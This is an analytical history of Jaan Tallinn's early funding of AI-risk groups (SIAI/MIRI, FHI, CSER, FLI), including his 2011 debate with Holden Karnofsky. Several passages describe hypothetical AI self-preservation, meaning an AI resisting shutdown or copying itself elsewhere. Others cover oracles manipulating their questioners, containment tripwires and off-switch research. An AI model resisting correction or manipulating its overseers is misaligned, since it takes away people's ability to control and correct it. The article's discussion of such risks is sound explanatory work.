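# Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy before the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2009 to 2018

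## How did a Skype engineer come to pay for work on AI risk?

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer who helped write the internet-calling software Skype and later became one of the first wealthy donors to research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He is concerned about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but Tallinn worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. When he began giving, nobody had built AGI, and few academics would discuss the prospect in public.

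Tallinn had been giving to AI work since at least 2009, when he wrote a $5,000 cheque. Over the next nine years he funded a changing set of small research groups, and in 2019 he moved much of his giving to a new organisation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of the sums never became public.

### Kazaa, Skype and the money

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father gave a few bright children access to mainframe computers, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science. Through the 1990s he wrote computer games with school friends while studying for a degree in theoretical physics. In 2000 he started working on Kazaa, a peer-to-peer file-sharing program, which let users' computers send music and films directly to one another instead of fetching them from a central server. Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu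 in April 2026 that a partner had once said Kazaa accounted for 60% of the world's internet traffic, though Tallinn did not know where the figure came from. Lawsuits followed on three continents, but they named the companies and not Tallinn, who was formally a contractor.

Skype, launched in 2003, used similar technology for phone calls. According to the national promotional site Estonia.ee, the Scandinavian entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis brought the business idea, and three Estonians (Tallinn, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu) wrote the software. Journalists often call Tallinn a co-founder, but his own CV, Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn, Curriculum Vitae* (2012), describes him as a "founding engineer" responsible for the overall architecture and major parts of the core code.

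eBay bought Skype in October 2005 for $2.6 billion in cash and stock, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Tallinn received his share of the proceeds through Ambient Sound Investments, a firm that four of Skype's engineers had set up as equal partners in 2003 to hold a minority stake in the company. The firm sold that stake at the end of 2005. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates his fortune to a sale in 2009, which must be a mistake.

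How much Tallinn made from the sale is less clear. The Baltic Times' *The many offspring of Skype* (2011) reported that a little over €100 million of the sale money stayed in Estonia and that most of it went to the engineers' firm. A quarter share of that would be roughly €12 million to €25 million, but this is a calculation from a newspaper's round number, not a documented sum. It is far below the $900 million at which a business publication estimated Tallinn's wealth in 2019. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, repeated that estimate and added that Tallinn by then held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. Tallinn was already rich when he made his early donations, but probably far less rich than he was in the 2020s.

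### From an essay to a cheque

Around 2007, Tallinn was still at Skype but looking for something else to do when he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist and research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit. The essay describes the arrival of smarter-than-human minds as the end of the human story so far, and puts it less than thirty years away.

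The essay was an odd start to a career in AI safety. When Yudkowsky announced it to a mailing list (*Sites*, 1996), he said it contained an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later came to think that a carelessly built superhuman AI would probably be a catastrophe, and this later writing persuaded Tallinn. Much of it had appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

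Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and posts, which were in no helpful order. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his phone. He told Hsu that the program also marked which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth following and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. He then spent most of a year reading them.

Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. He wrote that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity" and that he wanted to help. Soon afterwards, while in the San Francisco area for other meetings, he met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, where they talked for four hours. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn had understood the underlying ideas in detail, which he called very rare. After the meeting,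 Tallinn wrote SIAI a cheque for $5,000.

The email shows that Tallinn already agreed with the main claim before they met, so Semafor's description of him as a sceptic until that conversation is hard to accept as it stands. The meeting seems to have convinced him to act. He told Hsu that after it he was "sold" on having to do something.

The date of the meeting is fairly certain. Popular Science interviewed Tallinn in 2018 and put the meeting nine years earlier, Semafor gives March 2009, and Tallinn himself says 2009. The date of his first reading is less certain. Popular Science says 2007, while Tallinn, asked in 2026, said "2008, or was it even 2007". If he sent the email right after a year of reading, 2008 fits better.

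Tallinn may have given money to an existential-risk group before he wrote the Millbrae cheque. When the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, gave him an award in 2012, its announcement described him as a member of its advisory board, one of its ten largest donors since 2007, and one of SIAI's ten largest donors since 2010. The SIAI date is consistent with his giving $5,000 in 2009, which need not have put him in the top ten. The Lifeboat date, if right, means that he was giving to an existential-risk group about two years before he met Yudkowsky, which lends some support to 2007 as the year his interest began. But the foundation didn't say how much he gave, and "since 2007" could loosely mean that he joined the board that year and gave later. The Millbrae cheque is therefore the earliest of his gifts for which both the amount and the recipient are known.

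### The argument that persuaded him

Tallinn has said that he was convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1965, calling it an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes his argument that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further ways to improve, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

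If a system's rate of improvement is proportional to the level it has already reached, its ability grows exponentially, as infections do when each one causes more. That would leave time for argument and legislation if ability doubled every five years, but not if it doubled every day. The argument therefore also assumes that each round of improvement can be very short. Tallinn's example is a program that improves itself inside a data centre, without waiting for anyone to design and manufacture better chips. The result would be a hard takeoff, a jump to superhuman AI too fast for people to react to.

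Speed matters because the AI might arrive with a badly specified goal. A machine pursues the goal its programmers gave it, and it could harm people without malice if they were in the way. Tallinn likes to point out that humans have driven many species extinct as a side effect of doing something else. Programmers can switch off an ordinary faulty program and repair it. But a system much smarter than its makers could foresee the attempt and would have a reason to resist, since being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. It might also have already copied itself elsewhere. In the version Tallinn gave in 2018, the accident happens in a laboratory working on meta-learning, or training systems to get better at learning. The system begins to improve its own learning, and the staff can no longer turn it off.

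In May 2011 Tallinn discussed the argument with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of the call and the emails that followed. Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is the worst option. He said all forms of hard takeoff were dangerous because they were "one-way transitions that we can’t course-correct nor reverse".

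Karnofsky thought the story depended on too many particular assumptions. He argued that a powerful AI need not act at all and could just report the likely results of different actions. He later compared this to Google Maps, which displays a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this case, and the next day he replied that such an adviser might be too weak to count as a takeoff, or it might be strong enough to improve itself, in which case the original danger would return. If it could improve itself but did not, someone could still connect it to a trivial "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the adviser about which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

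Karnofsky also doubted that self-improvement was the easy route to AGI. He argued that programmers would have to understand what general intelligence consists of before they could tell a program which changes to its own code were good, and by then they could build the AGI themselves. Superhuman software such as chess programs had mostly come from people working out the right method, not from programs teaching themselves.

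This second objection has held up poorly. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that AI systems were grown, not built, and that companies tested them only afterwards. He also pointed to AI coding agents that help build their own successors. Evidently nobody had to define general intelligence first. His account gives less support to the short loop, because the feedback he described still ran mostly through companies, chip design and data centres. That fits Good's idea better than it fits an overnight jump.

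Amodei had a more basic objection. He suspected that the analogy of defusing a bomb was wrong, and that SIAI's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof lay with those who thought the work useless. That precedent is a reason to worry about AI, but it hardly shows that anyone in 2011 knew what to do about it.

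Tallinn's view became less fixed over time. By 2018 he gave some weight to a messier future in which AI reaches or exceeds human level, but neither people nor the AI itself understands how it works. He expected this to be destabilising even without a sudden takeoff in a laboratory, because humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet.

### Looking for bugs

In 2018, Tallinn described a programmer's way of choosing what to fund. He looks for a bug in an argument, and if he cannot find one, he gives the argument some credence, whatever the credentials of the person making it. He said years of programming had taught him what a fully specified thought is like, which helped him notice when someone was using a metaphor to blur two different things. He had judged the people he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute" this way.

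The method is attractive in a field with no track record, where requiring credentials would have ruled out nearly everyone. It is weaker against an objection like Amodei's, because an argument can be free of bugs, with each step following from the last, and still use concepts that don't correspond to anything in the world.

Perhaps for that reason, he spread his money across several groups. When smart people who shared his aims wanted to work on existential risk, he gave them seed money, and he gave them more later if they were still there and productive. He estimated that he had funded between 10 and 20 organisations and projects in about ten years; Popular Science counted 11 organisations. He described this approach in retrospect, in 2018, but in the 2011 call he had already said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups and that he knew of only two to five.

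Tallinn also used his reputation to support arguments that he believed but that respectable people were ignoring. Skype had given him what he called a brand, a reputation as a practical engineer. The clearest case of its influence is Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher with whom he later founded a research centre. Price had heard the arguments many times, and wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously because someone with a practical record in software did. In those years Tallinn's reputation may have been worth as much as his money, though its value can't be measured.

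### Nonprofits, and shares in DeepMind

In 2018 Tallinn said that almost all the organisations he supported were nonprofits, and gave a reason from computer science. A system with two targets will not do as well as possible on either, unless the same choice happens to be best for both. A company that wants to do good and make a profit will therefore eventually have to trade one against the other. He dismissed the usual pitch from AGI companies, which is to do fundamental research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, saying it almost never worked. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the trade-off is, and a nonprofit also has a second target in keeping its donors happy.

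Tallinn had nonetheless invested in one such company, DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and was trying to build general AI. He has known its co-founder Demis Hassabis since about 2011. Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the UK's official company register, lists him as a director from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014, with the occupation "Investor". He was one of five directors for most of that time. All the directors then in office left on the same day in January 2014, the year Google bought the company. By Tallinn's account, his investment fund skipped the first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the shares.

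Tallinn was alarmed about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Kahn wrote that the investment first alarmed him. He had met Yudkowsky in 2009, and he gave Karnofsky his double-digit estimate seven months before he joined the board.

Tallinn was worried about AI risk before he invested in DeepMind, and by his account that worry was why he invested. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had backed AI companies to "displace money that doesn’t care". His 1% stake in DeepMind cannot have displaced much, so if the plan worked there, it worked through his board seat. The public record does not show how he used the seat. By 2023 he considered the strategy a failure across the industry. The DeepMind money does not belong in any total of his philanthropy, because his fund was buying shares that it could later sell.

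## What did he give the Singularity Institute, and were its critics right?

The Singularity Institute was a very small charity when Tallinn wrote his $5,000 cheque in 2009, and two years later it still depended on a handful of donors. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting researchers, and some of Murray's colleagues. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel had therefore supplied between 36% and 50% of its income.

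Both sides treated these figures as rough estimates. Amy Willey, SIAI's chief operating officer, later gave the exact gross receipts for 2009 as $631,794, which fits the range. SIAI spent most of the money on people. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Room, board and stipends for the visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month.

In *SIAI* (2011), a reader of the discussion site Less Wrong with no ties to the institute examined its tax filings. The reader had expected many small donors but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue. The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a year's work. It had also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, almost a fifth of that year's receipts. The reader still decided to donate.

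### The Tallinn-Evans match

In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile-app startup, offered to match other people's donations to SIAI dollar for dollar until 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), Tallinn said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he thought SIAI was worth following "across 10 time zones".

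Other donors gave the full $125,000, and the match brought the total to $250,000 for SIAI's work in 2011, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* The match equaled about a quarter of SIAI's yearly spending, or half of what Thiel had given over the previous year.

Neither the donors nor SIAI published Tallinn's share. It would be $62,500 if the donors split the match equally. It is hard to know how much of the other $125,000 the match brought in, because some of the people who gave it would have given anyway.

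More money was not SIAI's most pressing need at the time. Its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a serious attempt to build a safe AGI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Tallinn said in May 2011 that SIAI seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, and he wanted it to think about how to scale up the search for answers.

### What Tallinn could vouch for

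Karnofsky had written on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks but that SIAI was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. When he repeated his doubts in the 2011 interview, the staff said Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. This led to the phone call of 10 May 2011, which Dario Amodei joined, and to emails that ran until 24 June.

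Karnofsky first asked on the call whether SIAI had produced papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn answered that his knowledge of its research was limited, but he thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He hoped for tools such as "tripwires" that an AGI would not notice and that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He said that, as a lifelong programmer, he could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right questions.

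Karnofsky wanted stronger evidence than that. If SIAI had rare insights into intelligence, he argued, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products it could sell, such as speech recognition software. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. But the comparison does not address Karnofsky's main reason for wanting such by-products, which was that they would be a sign the team was capable of the main task.

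So Tallinn's case rested much more on the size of the danger than on anything SIAI had done. He gave a double-digit estimate for a fatal AGI disaster and put the chance of AGI arriving within two decades at 10% or more. Karnofsky did not find the second estimate unreasonable, but he and Tallinn disagreed about whether SIAI's research would be any use when AGI came.

### Two ways for the research to become useless

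Karnofsky's first argument was that people working with narrow AI, meaning systems that are very good at one kind of task, would become far better at thinking about AGI well before anyone built it. One of his examples was a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level. People using such systems could quickly redo SIAI's work, and whatever it had worked out with the tools of 2011 would no longer matter. He compared SIAI's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

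Tallinn accepted that this might happen but said nobody could simply assume it would. The developers of narrow AI he had talked to were usually unaware of the safety problem, and those who did know about it had often learned about it from SIAI's work. He put the probability that narrow AI would prevent AGI from ever arriving at "significantly below 50%". But as Karnofsky pointed out, narrow AI could make SIAI's research obsolete without preventing AGI. On 22 June Tallinn proposed setting the role of narrow AI aside, and they never properly returned to it.

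They spent most of the emails on the second argument, that the first AGI would resemble Google Maps. Karnofsky sketched such a system in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, and reports the action with the best score without carrying it out. Karnofsky admitted that a greedy or malicious owner could do terrible things with the program, but he thought research on making an AI's own goals friendly would not help with that.

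Tallinn's main reply was that a short loop, the "master" program, would turn the adviser into an agent. He also thought competition would push people to add one, because groups with rival systems would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous owner of such a machine would probably already have won.

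In the comments on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a Less Wrong post about the exchange, one reader argued that reporting is a form of acting, because an answer changes what people do. If a system chooses its answers by predicting what will happen once it gives them, it is already choosing actions, and the loop is unnecessary. Karnofsky's code does not quite do this, since it scores the action it recommends and not the effect of recommending it, but much depends on that detail of the design.

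### Too many ANDs

In the last round of emails, Tallinn wrote that, as he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, AND that it would have no harmful side effects, AND that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind of AGI. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn gave the combination a probability of less than 10% because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence.

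The chance that all three conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two. If each of these is 90%, the result is about 73%. For the result to reach 99%, each would have to be about 99.7%, which is a lot of confidence to have about a machine that hasn't been built. So Tallinn was right that the position, as he had restated it, was too confident.

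His own figure, however, depends on how likely each condition is as well as how many there are. Three equally likely conditions have a combined probability of 10% only if each has a probability of about 46%. Someone who thought each condition fairly likely would get a much higher figure. Karnofsky also noted that almost any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conditions, but he thought SIAI's work would be useful only if many doubtful things were true at once.

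Tallinn's calculation also doesn't address the argument about narrow AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of narrow AI making SIAI's research obsolete before AGI arrives. The research could then matter in at most 20% of cases, however good Tallinn's reply is. If a Google Maps AGI were nearly certain in those cases, the research would have almost no chance of mattering. If the chance of a Google Maps AGI were only 10%, as Tallinn's upper figure suggests, the research could matter in 18% of all cases, and if it were 1%, in 19.8%.

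An 18% chance would still be worth a great deal if human extinction were at stake, and Tallinn could reasonably have ended his argument there. But 18% is only the chance that the problem is still open when AGI arrives. The chance that SIAI's research would then help solve it must be smaller, and Tallinn had said that he didn't know the research well.

Amodei's doubt about the bomb-defusing analogy would lower the figure further. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. If so, SIAI's research could do harm, and neither man had included that possibility in his probabilities. Karnofsky thought there was a strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years.

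Language models have since provided a fairly direct test of the second argument. Their developers first train them to predict text, and a model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a loop that gives the model a goal, carries out the commands it produces and feeds back the results. This is very nearly Tallinn's master program. OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on its owner's behalf, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands, both appeared in early 2025, and by 2026 such agents were ordinary products. Karnofsky had expected people to hold back until they were "very confident in the safety of doing so", but they did not. Claude Code normally asks permission before it changes a file, but users can avoid the wait by choosing an option with the word "dangerously" in its name. But the predictors did come first, and for several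 years most people used them as advisers, much as Karnofsky had imagined. AI systems also now do some of the research on AI safety, which partly supports his argument about narrow AI, although they haven't made human work on the subject unnecessary.

### The critique of 2012

The exchange did not persuade Karnofsky. In 2012 he published a long critique of SIAI on Less Wrong, repeating both arguments and adding a harsher one. Even if SIAI designed an AGI with what it believed were friendly goals, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people checked the proof, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought SIAI might be making things worse by encouraging people to build agents at all.

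Karnofsky was no more impressed by the organisation. It had few achievements an outsider could recognise, and he doubted that its best-known backers shared its views. Thiel, for example, seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI will be a catastrophe by default. That doubt could not apply to Tallinn, who had said plainly what he believed. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside in a fund until a better option appeared.

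Karnofsky was right about SIAI's management, and its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, largely accepted those complaints. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not clearly answered in anything SIAI had written. By then SIAI had a strategic plan and a donor database, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts.

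The same comments contain some of the best evidence of what the early donations did. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, that others had tried and failed, and that SIAI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had funding. SIAI hired Muehlhauser in September 2011, and the Tallinn-Evans money helped to fund it that year. Muehlhauser was less sure that money had been the obstacle, since many of his reforms cost very little. If Yudkowsky was right, donors like Tallinn kept a badly run charity going until someone competent arrived, which was a real benefit but not one that anybody could have counted on beforehand.

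The argument about tools also continued in the comments. A systems administrator said he wrote programs to answer a question and, once their answers were reliable, had them act on those answers with as little human input as possible. He called the step from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". His example matched what later happened to language models better than much of the theory did.

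Karnofsky later helped to fund the organisation he had criticised. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and had Karnofsky as its executive director, gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI told supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement and that the two organisations still disagreed about its research. The grants continued, and MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated on 30 April 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's total at $15.9 million, nearly ten times the figure listed for Tallinn. This does not prove that Tallinn had been right in 2011, because by 2016 MIRI had better management and more published research, but it suggests that Karnofsky's verdict was less final than it sounded.

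### Adding up the gifts

Despite Karnofsky's advice to hold back, Tallinn joined at least three more joint matches, in MIRI's summer challenges of 2012, 2013 and 2014.

| Challenge | Matching money | Donors named alongside Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | Edwin Evans |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Tomer Kagan and Alexei Andreev, among others |
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall, Alexei Andreev |
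| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall |

All four fundraisers reached their limit, so the matching donors owed $675,000 between them. Tallinn owed only part of this, but MIRI did not publish how the donors split the match in any of the four.

Popular Science reported in late 2018 that Tallinn had given MIRI more than $600,000 since the first cheque, which is the best total for the years up to then. It reported that Thiel's foundation had given $1.6 million, so Tallinn was by then an important donor but well behind Thiel.

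MIRI's own lists give higher figures. *Top Contributors* credited Tallinn with $1,085,447 in November 2021 and $1,631,447 in April 2026, just above the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000. These are lifetime totals, so they include gifts made after 2018. They also include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged", which may be other people's money, so subtracting $600,000 from the 2021 figure does not necessarily give the amount he donated after 2018. The 2021 and 2026 editions both separately list the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity through which he made some of his later gifts, and the 2026 edition also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

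### The Center for Applied Rationality

Some of the 2012 matching money may have helped to start a second organisation. SIAI had long taught reasoning skills alongside its work on AI, and that summer it was turning the teaching into a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR was already testing two apps. One trained players to change their beliefs by the right amount after hearing what others believed, and the other trained them to judge how confident they should be. Karnofsky was sceptical of this work as well. He had seen no good evidence that SIAI's staff were unusually rational, let alone that they could train others to be.

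Donors to the summer drive could earmark their gifts for CFAR, according to *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). Muehlhauser told supporters in MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that their contributions would help "finish launching CFAR". Tallinn was one of the matching donors, so he probably paid for a little of the launch, but SIAI did not publish how much of the $300,000 went to CFAR. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that CFAR was preparing its own fundraiser.

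None of these announcements records a gift from Tallinn to CFAR itself. He may well have made one, since CFAR was soon raising its own money and MIRI had no reason to report CFAR's donors. CFAR later received grants from BERI.

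## What did he do for FHI, CSER, FLI and other groups?

MIRI and CFAR worked outside universities, and Tallinn wanted academics to take AI risk seriously too. He gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and helped start the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston in 2014. Other donors soon gave FHI and FLI far more than he did.

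### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including existential risk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers, reports that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years. The Oxford Martin School, a research school within the University of Oxford, supplied about 60% of its funding up to 2016. Another 20% came from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Private donors supplied the rest.

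The private money probably mattered more than its share suggests. An FHI staff member complained online that a lack of philanthropists forced them to chase academic grants and, to win them, do work they thought less important.

Tallinn was one of FHI's philanthropic donors, and he called it "the most interesting place in the universe". Popular Science put his gifts to FHI at more than $310,000 by late 2018, or roughly £240,000 at that year's exchange rate. Private individuals gave FHI £760,000 before 2016, by Sandberg's count. If Tallinn had made all his gifts by then, he would have supplied between a quarter and a third of that, but nobody has published the dates.

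It is also unclear what his money paid for. Popular Science presented Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician whom FHI hired in 2011, as one of the researchers Tallinn funded, but did not say that Tallinn's gifts paid his salary. Armstrong studied ways of containing a superhuman AI. In a 2012 paper, he and Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that its makers confine and allow only to answer questions. Karnofsky had described a similar adviser to Tallinn a year earlier. Armstrong was more worried about the idea than Karnofsky was, because an oracle could manipulate the people questioning it. He suggested limiting the length of conversations and banning questions that might upset the world order. He also suggested telling the oracle to keep some rough measure of human survival steady, such as the number of people crossing the street in Tokyo.

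Armstrong also worked on an off switch for AI. Tallinn said that an AI would resist the switch unless it placed equal value on the world where it exists and the world where it doesn't. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a way to get reward-learning systems to ignore interruptions, so that they don't learn to avoid them. But the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists this paper among the results of its own grants, which Tallinn did not fund. No published source links a particular post or project at FHI to Tallinn's money.

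Open Philanthropy later gave FHI far more than Tallinn did. It granted £1.6 million in 2017. In October 2018, it and the foundation Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, about 55 times Tallinn's total. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) calls this the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, with £6 million of it committed up front.

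FHI closed in April 2024 without having spent a large part of that money. The faculty had little capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. So a lack of money limited FHI much more in the early years than after 2018, and if Tallinn gave early, his few hundred thousand dollars probably did more good than the comparison with Open Philanthropy suggests.

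### A taxi in Copenhagen

CSER came out of a chance conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. Tallinn told Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price described the ride in the *New York Times* in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013).

Tallinn has said that his reputation in software won Price over, but Price's account is milder. Price already knew of Good's intelligence explosion and doesn't say he had dismissed it, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". He was also impressed that Tallinn was spending much of his time trying to improve the odds.

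A philosopher can't easily check whether a program could improve itself without limit, so it was reasonable for Price to give weight to an accomplished programmer's view. But building an internet phone service does not make someone an expert on AI, so this was fairly weak evidence, and Price seems to have treated it that way. He wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. His own argument was that human intelligence is constrained by biological limits, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare for its brain. Machines don't share those limits and may one day control the world around them better than people can. He saw no good reason to be confident that humans would come through that in reasonable shape. This argument doesn't require a hard takeoff, so it is easier to defend than the one that had persuaded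 Tallinn.

Price knew another Cambridge academic with similar worries, the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had warned mostly about biotechnology. He brought Rees and Tallinn together, and in 2012 the three founded CSER. Tallinn gave nearly $200,000 at the start, according to Popular Science. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, became the first executive director.

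By 2018 CSER had 20-odd researchers, far more than $200,000 could have supported for long. Its other funders included the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for a project on managing extreme technological risk, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. Tallinn's contribution was to get the centre started, and the taxi ride may have mattered as much to that as the money.

CSER also studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these subjects were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped people would come because of a danger they already accepted and stay because of AI.

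The remark overstates his view. In the same year he said that synthetic biology and AI had always been very close contenders for the most urgent risk, because synthetic biology is cheap and easy to use destructively. He thought AI was different because people can use intelligence to control a dangerous germ, but perhaps not to control something more intelligent than they are.

It is also doubtful that the plan worked as he described. Price mentions a Cambridge zoologist who was most worried about designer bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched. Someone like that could spend a whole career at CSER without moving on to AI. Even so, working alongside respected scientists who studied other dangers probably made the AI researchers look less eccentric, which was part of what Tallinn wanted.

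### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn founded FLI in March 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Volunteers ran it at first. He and another donor, Matt Wage, provided seed funding, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by the Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento on a Spanish government site for start-ups. The profile gives no amounts.

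Tallinn's clearest gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was funding its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 people met for three days to discuss the future of AI. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI thanks him for having "single handedly funded" the meeting. FLI did not publish the cost, but it spent $2.9 million in 2015, including 5% on conferences, mainly this one, which suggests a cost of roughly $145,000. The true cost could be higher, because FLI may have paid some of the bills in 2014 and Tallinn may have paid others directly.

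The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to keep AI beneficial, which more than 8,600 people eventually signed. It also led to a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk, who said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important. On the estimate above, Musk's pledge was nearly 70 times what the conference cost. Tallinn doesn't deserve credit for all of it, because Musk was already an adviser to CSER (CSER 2015) and might well have given without a conference. But the meeting gave him evidence that researchers cared about safety and a list of things to fund.

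FLI then invited grant applications, and almost 300 teams asked for about $105 million in total. Musk had set aside $6 million for this round, at $2 million a year for three years, so FLI could not spend it all if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to work around this limit and to fund good proposals that FLI would otherwise have turned down. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced in July that 37 teams would share about $7 million.

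None of the $7 million came from Tallinn. According to Open Philanthropy, it and Musk were the round's only funders. But more than a quarter of the total was for groups that Tallinn had supported, or probably supported. The panel recommended $1.5 million for a new centre under Bostrom, nearly five times what Tallinn had given FHI by late 2018. It also recommended about $300,000 for two MIRI projects and $111,757 for CFAR. Most of the remainder went to university researchers, including $342,727 for Stuart Russell at Berkeley, the largest of the ordinary project grants.

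Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but had some complaints about the process. FLI received significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than its estimate had implied. It had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have led some strong teams to withdraw. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why so few winners worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In hindsight, this was a serious gap, because companies used deep learning to build the AI systems that people now worry about.

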